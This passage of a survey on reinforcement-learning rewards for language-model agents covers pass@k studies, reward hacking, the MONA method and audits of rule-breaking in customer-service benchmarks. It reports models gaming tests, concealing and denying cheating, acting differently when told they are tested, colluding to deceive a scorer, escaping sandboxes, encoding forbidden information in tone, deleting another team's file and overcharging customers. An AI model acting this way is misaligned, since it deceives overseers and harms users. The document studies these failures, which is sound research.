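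Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared models trained with outcome rewards to the same models before that training. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics set, for example, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved around 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

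Lucky guesses could inflate an untrained model's scores when it has hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had answered correctly. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Results on programming problems were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

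A small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, left single-attempt success about the same but made pass@128 much lower than without the penalty. This is surprising because the penalty keeps a model close to its untrained version, which solved more problems when given many attempts. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved clearly more problems than the same model without that training, whether it had few attempts or many. A teacher's steps can therefore give a model solutions that the teacher can already produce but the model would rarely find alone.

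### Replies from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that models learn to solve new problems even as the total number they can solve falls. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as automatic answer checks.) They tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during ordinary outcome training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems it could solve before.

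The proposed explanation for the fall in pass@256, the chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, is continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds and the true success rate is 1/8, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further updates can't raise it, but they can narrow the range of solutions that the model tries. This argument is somewhat too strong, because a single success can also come from a problem with a true success rate of 1%, where pass@256 is about 92%. The training results are still consistent with it. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, the average single-attempt score on two difficult test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

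Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Training on them can only make wrong attempts less likely, yet it raised pass@256 above the untrained model's level on difficult tests. Outcome training can therefore extend what a model solves, at least by this measure, if it concentrates on problems like these.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses among problems that the untrained model solves only occasionally. In a small group of attempts, the rare correct approach may not appear, and training can commit the model to a wrong approach before the correct one turns up. There is little to lose on problems that the model never solved, and the risk is lower on those it solves often.

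Other researchers have reported that longer outcome training on more varied tasks keeps the trained model ahead even with many attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reconciles the two findings with a theorem. If training reduces success on the hardest problems, the untrained model must overtake the trained one, under an assumption about how finely the test covers those problems. The untrained model doesn't overtake the trained one if training doesn't reduce success on them.

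Some of the dispute is about what to measure. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) describes an objection that outcome training makes intermediate reasoning more valid, which a count of correct final answers can miss. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gives Yue and colleagues some support, finding that outcome training changes a model's answers but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

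The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that outcome training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, but may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for the model. This seems the best reading of the evidence. Yue and colleagues tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters with the training methods of early 2025, so their results don't set a limit on what models can discover through outcome training.

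### Counting different solutions

Pass@k counts the problems a model can solve, not the number of ways it can solve each one. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses what happens to several correct solutions of the same problem during training. In STaR, a method that repeatedly trains a model on its own correct solutions, the ratio between the probabilities a and b of two correct solutions changes at the rate

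change in ln(a ÷ b) = (a − b) ÷ total probability of all correct solutions

If a is 0.3, b is 0.2 and there are no other correct solutions, the right-hand side is 0.2, so a gains on b. The gap grows faster as it widens, until one solution takes over. Under GRPO, two correct solutions get the same advantage, so in theory their ratio stays constant. In practice, random sampling can shift the ratio, and nothing pulls it back. A template bonus for one solution would steadily shift the ratio towards it.

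*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts different solutions using the same executable check that assigns the reward. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a stronger KL penalty preserved more variety but lowered pass@8. Yue and colleagues also found that a KL penalty lowered success over many attempts, so preserving variety doesn't guarantee solving more problems.

No comparable measurement seems to exist for rewards that depend on matching a template. Researchers could train three versions of the same model, one with an outcome reward alone, one with a single template and one with many templates, then count the different successful routes each version uses. For the refund agent, the researchers could start by counting how many correct refunds use S instead of C. DeepMind charted the mix of units that AlphaStar's agents built during training, but those charts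 don't compare agents trained with and without the strategy reward.

### Following a template early and leaving it later

These results suggest that a template can widen an agent's search early in training and limit it later. The evidence for the early benefit is stronger. Human openings gave AlphaStar strategies that it would almost never have found by chance, and a modest amount of imitation made reinforcement learning possible in Chu and colleagues' card game.

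The evidence for a later cap is less direct. AlphaGo Zero surpassed programs that had learned from human games, and too much imitation left Chu and colleagues' navigation model unable to adapt. However, neither experiment tested an adherence reward that stayed in place throughout training. AlphaStar's strategy rewards were often switched off, which may be one reason they did so little visible harm.

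An agent can also learn when to stop following the expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an algorithm that keeps comparing the agent's performance with the quality of the expert's guidance. It relies on the expert while that guidance is useful and on the agent's own experience once the agent can do better. The agent earned up to 130% more reward than one trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that doesn't use an expert.

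Their algorithm needs only a record of the situations the expert passed through, not the expert's actions. A second version, for agents that can't perform those actions, looks for another way to reach a later situation on the expert's route. It learned up to 64% faster than the methods they compared it with. A refund agent that worked this way could respond to a broken C by finding S, then return to the expected route to issue the refund and notify the customer.

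## Experiments on how each reward is gamed

An agent that is free to look for new routes may find one that earns the reward without doing the task. This happens with both result rewards and step rewards. Most of the recent figures on outcome tests come from models that had finished training, while much of the evidence on step rewards comes from training runs in which the reward kept rising as the agent got worse.

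### Passing a test without doing the task

A test checks only some features of a result, and an agent can earn the reward by getting just those features right. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list, and the only test uses the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A function that returns its input unchanged will pass. If the tests use several unsorted lists and the agent can read them, it can write a function that recognises each list and returns a stored answer. Both functions earn the same reward as one that sorts any list, so training reinforces all three equally.

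An agent can also solve a test task with information that it wasn't meant to have and wouldn't have in the real situation. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". In cybersecurity tests, an agent typically has to break into a system and find a hidden string called a flag, and checking only the flag doesn't show how the agent found it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that models searched the internet for published solutions and read files containing the flags.

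Sometimes the agent reaches the goal but causes damage that the test doesn't measure. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This would pass a test that checks only free space, just as trajectory 2 passes a check of the final database despite its early order lookup.

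### How often finished models cheat

That storage task comes from a set of 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. An agent cheats in these scenarios if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The table shows the share of runs in which nine of the 20 models cheated:

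| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Results also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie here, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found cheating rates of about 10% and 30%, respectively, on a different benchmark.

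A model may also behave differently when told it is being tested. In one of peralice's scenarios, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative, but they suggest that a low rate on a recognisable test may understate how often a model cheats in ordinary work.

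Cheating is harder to measure when the agent conceals it. In some of peralice's runs, Fable 5.2 described its solution with numbers that differed from those in its code, and the grader's accusations at first looked like mistakes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

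Kouremetis examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so they passed by cheating in about 15% of attempts. NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs it examined from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but it used old logs and a different detection method, and warned that it could have missed cases.

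Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. This rate is measured differently from the share of passes. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

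Telling agents the outcome criterion can be enough to make them start cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions.

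Agents have also cheated together outside such experiments. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the same benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the training reward. The models differ in size, data and safety training, among other things, and mentioning tests in a prompt is different from rewarding a model for passing them. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice and change only how the reward is used, as Google DeepMind did in its work on a method called MONA, described below.

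### Points for progress

Rewards for intermediate steps led to gaming long before language-model agents existed. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

Suppose each metre of progress earns one point. A circle that brings the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and then takes it 40 metres back earns 40 points per lap. Subtracting a point for each metre away from the goal reduces each lap's total to zero, which is the kind of correction the shaping theorem requires.

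An agent can exploit a learned step reward even without such an obvious gap. In one of Choudhury's runs with AgentPRM, using a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate rose to 82%, then began to fall after about 400 training steps and dropped to 70%. The reward model's scores on validation tasks kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline.

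This happened even though a KL penalty kept the agent close to its previous version. Choudhury also tried to detect the problem by training several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when the agent exploited one of them. Instead, all the scores kept rising. The models had all learned from the same agent's attempts, so they probably made the same mistakes. Measuring actual success did reveal the problem, but Choudhury notes that this is difficult at scale.

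Even without further training, using a reward model to choose among actions can favor those it mistakenly scores too high. Choudhury had the agent propose 16 actions at each turn and take the one with the highest score. This raised the success rate from 73.9% to 84.3% after the first round of training, but only from 88.1% to 91.0% after the third. Choudhury attributes the smaller gain partly to the limited room for improvement and partly to the agent exploiting the reward model.

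### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

The way a program combines step scores affects how easily an agent can game them. Consider two solutions to a mathematics problem, scored from 0 to 1 at each step:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| One bad step and four easy ones | 0.8, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.1 |

When an agent is trained on the sum of its later step scores, it can make up for a fatal mistake by adding easy steps that score well. *Stop Summation* (Jie Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the minimum of those scores instead, so that extra steps can't offset the mistake. In its experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost at once, while training on the minimum reached results comparable to those of training with an automatic answer check in about 30% of the training steps. Adding answer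 checks for a small share of the problems reduced gaming further.

Using the minimum step score as the reward may encourage an agent to write very few steps, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. It also makes the whole reward depend on one score, so if the reward model wrongly gives a score of 0.1 to a valid but unfamiliar step, the rest of the solution can't compensate.

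### Rewarding half of a template match

The same conflict between too many steps and too few appears in rewards for matching a template. Lee and colleagues' TACReward combines fitness, which falls when the model's solution lacks activities in the teacher's, with precision, which falls when the process model built from that solution allows activities that the teacher didn't use. To see what each part contributes, they trained a model for 240 steps on fitness alone, on precision alone, and on both:

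| Part of the match rewarded | Effect on the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Fitness only | Longer, with more activities |
| Precision only | Shorter, with fewer activities and less certain word choices |
| Both | Moderate length and the most certain word choices |

Using either part of the reward alone lowered benchmark scores. Lee and colleagues had predicted the changes in length from the definitions of the two parts. A model rewarded only for covering the teacher's activities can add more kinds of steps to avoid missing any of the teacher's, while one rewarded only for avoiding extra activities can leave out steps it needs.

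The mining algorithm may add to the first effect because it can turn repeated activities into loops, which permit many different orders. A long, repetitive solution could therefore produce a loose process model that fits almost any teacher, much like the flower model in process mining. Precision counteracts this, and the combined reward limited the length of solutions over 240 steps, but a model might still find a subtler way to exploit both parts of the reward in a longer run.

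TACReward was a reasonable sign of quality in models that had not yet been trained on it. Lee and colleagues scored solutions from four such models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and correct solutions got higher scores than wrong ones for all four models. AgentPRM's scores also predicted success at first and became misleading only as the agent learned to raise them.

Lee and colleagues suggest using TACReward for loan assessment, where the template could list the steps a credit analyst should take. Such a template could miss serious misconduct. In an experiment by Google DeepMind, a loan agent took the expected steps but hid forbidden information in the wording.

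### How MONA removes later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of gaming in *MONA*. In single-step reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward with one undesired action, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers to its tests. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent earns the reward only by combining two or more steps, such as writing weak tests and then a bad program that passes them.

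In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

An early action that makes later rewards easier to get can therefore be worthwhile even if it earns nothing itself. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces this with

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, makes this estimate without seeing what happens afterwards. For the refund agent, an overseer could approve an eligibility check because it helps prevent wrong refunds. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

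The training program collects complete attempts as usual, cuts them into one-step episodes, and adjusts the probability of each action according to that step's reward alone. Giving feedback on every step doesn't by itself stop an agent from benefiting by setting up high scores in advance. The process version of GRPO, for example, still allows this because it adds the scores of later steps to each token's advantage.

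Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to choose an action for its effect on later states or rewards, because those don't count towards that action's score. The agent still has an incentive to make the current action look good, including by misleading the overseer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had made a similar argument about judging actions separately, but they hadn't tested it.

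### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards for both.

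Both kinds of agent improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent settled on programs that always returned one constant value.

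Agents given ordinary training earned more measured reward, but their programs did worse on high-quality tests that the agents hadn't written. Both kinds of agent had tried the gaming strategy during training, but MONA didn't reward weak tests for making the next step easier. This experiment is much stronger evidence about the effect of a training reward than the cheating rates of finished models, although the setup was artificial. For example, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, to give training more room to improve it.

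The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. By design, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. A monitor read each summary and penalised any reference to nationality.

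The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 with almost no penalties. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications, both with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, only the nationality differed. The Welsh applicant's summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the English applicant's warned of very little disposable income. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed about the same, close to the best possible without using nationality.

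The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still used tone instead. They suspect the original model already tended to avoid mentioning it. Still, penalising a model's written reasoning can reduce what it discloses without reducing the behaviour, as Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

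The ordinary agent would have passed a template check for event names, because it summarised each application and then made a decision, as instructed. A more detailed template that required one sentence about income and another about employment would also have missed the signal in the tone of those sentences.

The third experiment tested longer plans in a simple grid world. An agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for a double reward. The researchers varied how many steps of future reward counted. When only one step counted, as in MONA, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. When enough steps counted, it learned to block the camera.

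Here the approval came from the value of a policy that already behaved as intended, and some runs added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons gave good performance without gaming even when there was a lot of noise. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. In another test, the agent began by always blocking the camera, and training with MONA stopped it, so the method can remove gaming an agent has already learned as well as keep it from discovering the trick.

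### Approval that depends on results

MONA loses its protection if the approval comes from results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence the fixed copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected decisions again.

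If the final check has a flaw, methods that infer step rewards from outcomes, such as AgentPRM and ReasonRAG, will give higher step scores to actions that help the agent exploit it. MONA's overseer must instead judge whether an action seems useful before its outcome is known.

Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for overseers to approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves. But this is very restrictive, because the agent can use only plans that its overseers could carry out. They expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, which is the approach used in the programming and loan experiments. Overseers could also consult a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, but that could bring gaming back. In the loan task, traders who noticed the hidden nationality might correctly predict a high reward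 without mentioning that the agent was cheating.

### What MONA gives up

In theory, MONA can match ordinary reinforcement learning if the overseer knows the true value of every action. If the approval instead equals the average result an expert would achieve after the action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore improve on imitation but may still miss the best plan. In the two-step task from Jia and colleagues, for example, an overseer who expected a bad second action on either route would prefer route B, and the agent would earn 2/3 instead of the 1 available on route A.

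Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have had little reason to approve the move in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. That would be a pure loss in Go, where the final score is reliable. But when the outcome check is unreliable, an overseer may be unable to tell a brilliant strategy from one that exploits the check.

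MONA also doesn't prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still read its tests and store the expected answers in the program. Dividing the work into smaller steps makes each one easier to check, but the right size is hard to know in advance. Even with a short horizon, an agent might set up a later exploit by accident while doing something else that earns approval.

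Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding information in their opening bids, but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this result to the training setup, which had longer attempts and updated two agents at once.

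In early 2025, MONA's developers advised against using it for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead, because gaming was still fairly easy to detect and its consequences were limited. They expected MONA to become useful when agents act in ways people can't reliably check.

Some training on templates has a short horizon like MONA's. Deng and colleagues reward each step for resembling the teacher's and give no credit for what follows, so their model can't gain by setting up a later reward. But they use a similarity score where MONA uses an overseer's judgement, so a step that matches the template without serving its purpose still earns full reward.

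## Audits of agents on tasks governed by rules

A customer-service agent usually has to obey written rules as well as meet the customer's request. In τ-bench and *τ²-Bench*, those rules appear only in the agent's instructions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that the tools will make a forbidden change to a booking as long as the call is well formed, so compliance depends on the model. A check of the final database can catch a forbidden change afterwards, but not a false statement to the customer or a missing disclosure. In several audits from 2026, researchers therefore reviewed whole trajectories and counted the successes in which the agent had broken a rule.

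### Violations in successful runs

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. Each model attempted every task four times, with another model playing the customer. GPT-5 then acted as judge, reading the policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript, and applying six checks. All the failures below come from airline runs that earned full reward.

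| Check | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the rules | Mistral changed a flight's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | Its statements about the rules are true | Kimi invented a 48-hour free cancellation window |
| Execution consistency | It does what it says it does | GPT-5 got the customer's confirmation but never made the tool call |
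| Data faithfulness | It reports retrieved data correctly | Kimi gave a departure time of 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. |
| Intent adherence | It respects the customer's stated wishes | GPT-5 transferred a customer who had refused a transfer |
| Question fulfilment | It answers direct questions or explains why not | GPT-5 transferred a customer without answering a question |

Cao and colleagues counted a success as clean only if it passed all six checks:

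| Model and domain | Successes | Clean successes | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks reversed one ranking. Mistral beat Kimi in retail on the ordinary score, but Kimi had more successes without a violation. The checks also made all three models look much less reliable. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% without a violation in any of them. Neither of the other models exceeded 6% on this measure in either domain.

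Some of the violations would have cost customers money. In one run, a customer agreed to pay $69 to upgrade a ticket, but Mistral had understated the original fare and hadn't looked up the new one. The upgrade cost $209, and Mistral charged that amount without asking again. The run still earned full reward because the database contained the right ticket. In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 retrieved a record showing that she had regular membership, but told the human employee taking over the case that she was Gold. The database was unchanged, as the task required, so this run also counted as a success.

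### Errors by the judge and the benchmark

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them. Removing the seven false alarms still leaves violations in 25% of GPT-5's successes, 35% of Kimi's and 75% of Mistral's. The retail figures are less certain because the researchers didn't review every flagged case. In a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments, they confirmed 89%.

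Missed violations could matter more. The researchers report no similar review of the successes that the judge passed, and GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as its competitors'. If it missed violations in nine of its own 88 clean airline runs, the share of its successes with violations would rise from 27% to 34%.

The manual review wasn't entirely consistent either. On the same task, Mistral and GPT-5 both told the customer that travel insurance can't be added after booking. Cao and colleagues call this an invented restriction in Mistral's case and a correct refusal in GPT-5's. The inconsistency didn't change the total, because Mistral's run had other violations, including a flight that didn't exist.

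The range of 27% to 78% also combines minor and serious violations. Misstating a baggage allowance disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised charge does, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that weighting violations by risk would be a natural extension. Only 50 of the 131 flagged airline cases included a failure of policy compliance, the check on the agent's actions. Such failures occurred in about 11% of GPT-5's airline successes, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's. These figures still include some unnecessary transfers to a human employee, but they leave out false statements that could do real harm, such as Kimi's wrong departure time.

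Other faults were in the benchmark. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it or change the date, then offered to book a separate new ticket, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. It earned full reward, but would have earned zero if it had made the booking. The grader treated any change to the database as a failure, although the task's written criteria only prohibited cancelling or changing the original ticket.

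Faults like this are common in the airline tasks. Princeton HAL, a Princeton University project that compares agents, has a *Benchmark* page for the original set that lists known problems in grading or task descriptions for 24 of the 50 tasks. The highest accuracy on all 50 is 58.8%. On the 26 tasks without known problems, the top-ranked agent scores 83.1%. The excluded tasks may also have been harder, so faulty grading may not explain the whole difference.

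### The basic economy workaround

Cao and colleagues faulted Kimi for telling a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified but not mentioning that the cabin can be upgraded. Claude Opus 4.5 used the same exception as a loophole in a *τ²-Bench* flight-booking task and was marked as failing.

The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights. It also states that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights" and allows flight changes in the other cabins. Opus 4.5 therefore upgraded the customer's cabin and then changed the flights. The grader's expected response was a refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes a second workaround, in which the agent cancelled a ticket and made a new booking, reasoning that this wasn't a modification.

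Anthropic corrected several problems in the airline tasks and their grading, including the treatment of these loopholes, and tested its models again:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The workaround can't be credited with all of Opus 4.5's 17.7-point gain, because the corrections included other changes and the other two models also improved. Opus 4.5 was level with Sonnet 4.5 before the corrections and led it by 10 points after them.

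One reading is that Opus 4.5 found a valid solution. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the method "insightful (and legitimate)". Each step was allowed, and the model noted that the customer would pay more. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, also considers this aligned behaviour unless the agent is told to follow the spirit of the rules. Human representatives had made similar arrangements for the blogger, who argues that an airline should fix the rule if it dislikes the result.

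The other reading is that the agent evaded the rule's purpose. The system card describes the upgrade as a way to reach an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent, and describes a gap between following the letter of instructions and following their spirit. Even the enthusiastic launch post says that clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

The better reading depends on what the airline wanted to protect. If basic economy is cheap because it is inflexible, a customer who upgrades and keeps the better cabin has paid for the flexibility, and the airline loses little. The system card also mentions downgrading the ticket again after changing the flights. If the airline refunded the difference, the customer would get the flexibility almost for free, and it is much harder to argue that the airline would accept that.

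Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes when the policy explicitly stated that the aim was to prevent any route to a modification. This suggests that the model was following the text closely, not disregarding the airline's authority. However, the system card includes no figures for this test, and a company can only close loopholes it has noticed. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or measure how well they follow policy.

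Clearer wording may not always be possible, since many real policies are ambiguous. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) presents a retail benchmark whose policies allow several valid interpretations. A grader that accepts only one answer would reject some reasonable decisions on such tasks.

### Binding rules and customary steps

Some rules are binding because breaking them is itself a harm, whatever the final result. Charging $209 to a customer who agreed to $69 is wrong even if the customer gets the right ticket. The privacy rule in the refund example is binding for the same reason. Other steps are customary, meaning they are just the usual way to get something done. Checking eligibility with C is customary when S works equally well.

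*SABER* (2025) offers some evidence on how many departures from the usual steps matter. It analysed agents' runs on τ-bench and separated actions that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking, from those that don't, such as looking one up. For the strongest models, each additional deviation in an action that changes the environment reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% reduction in the odds would lower an 80% chance of success to about 24%. Deviations in other actions had little or no effect.

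This supports leaving agents free to choose how they gather information. But success in τ-bench depends mainly on the final database, so the analysis would also classify an unauthorised lookup as harmless. Measuring how a step affects the outcome therefore can't establish whether the step is binding.

Many checks fall between these two kinds, because skipping them does no harm until something is wrong. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight and says it was booked this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, so an agent that takes the customer's word for it reaches the right result if the customer is honest. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a near miss and developed a way to detect it:

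1. A language model translates the written policy into programs that check whether each change to the database is allowed.
2. For every change the agent made, the detector runs the relevant program and notes which information it needs.
3. The detector searches the earlier part of the trajectory for a lookup that supplied this information.
4. If it finds none, and the final result was nevertheless correct, the run is a near miss.

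In the third step, the detector accepts any lookup that provides the same information. For example, an agent can confirm that a flight is available by checking its status or by searching for all flights on the route. By contrast, *Beyond IVR* (2026) introduces JourneyBench, which scores how closely agents follow the sequences of actions required by a company's operating procedures, so its score is closer to an adherence reward.

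Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times on each of 50 corrected airline tasks. Near misses made up between 8% and 17% of the runs in which the agent changed the database. Agents skipped the check that a new flight was available more often than any other check. A model's rate of near misses had no clear relationship with its rate of open policy violations, so a developer who measured only the violations could overlook the near misses.

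These rates depend on the quality of the detector. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. A detector written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly, but one written by another model reported more than twice as many near misses. The researchers used the Claude Sonnet 4 detector for their main results.

### Legal duties and house procedures

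In some tasks, the law requires a particular step. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 53 rules drawn from regulations and 120 customer-service tasks in areas such as banking, insurance and healthcare. In one task, a customer tells a bank about an error in an electronic payment. Under US rules, if the bank requires written confirmation, it must say so and give an address when the customer first reports the error. An agent that files the dispute correctly but leaves out this notice fails the process check. Programs checked things like the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a language model judged what the agent told the customer.

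Seven models made 840 attempts. They reached the correct result in 582, but 466 of those, or 80%, failed a process check. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same success rate of 77.5%, but GLM-5.1 passed both the result and process checks in 21.7% of its attempts, compared with 13.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

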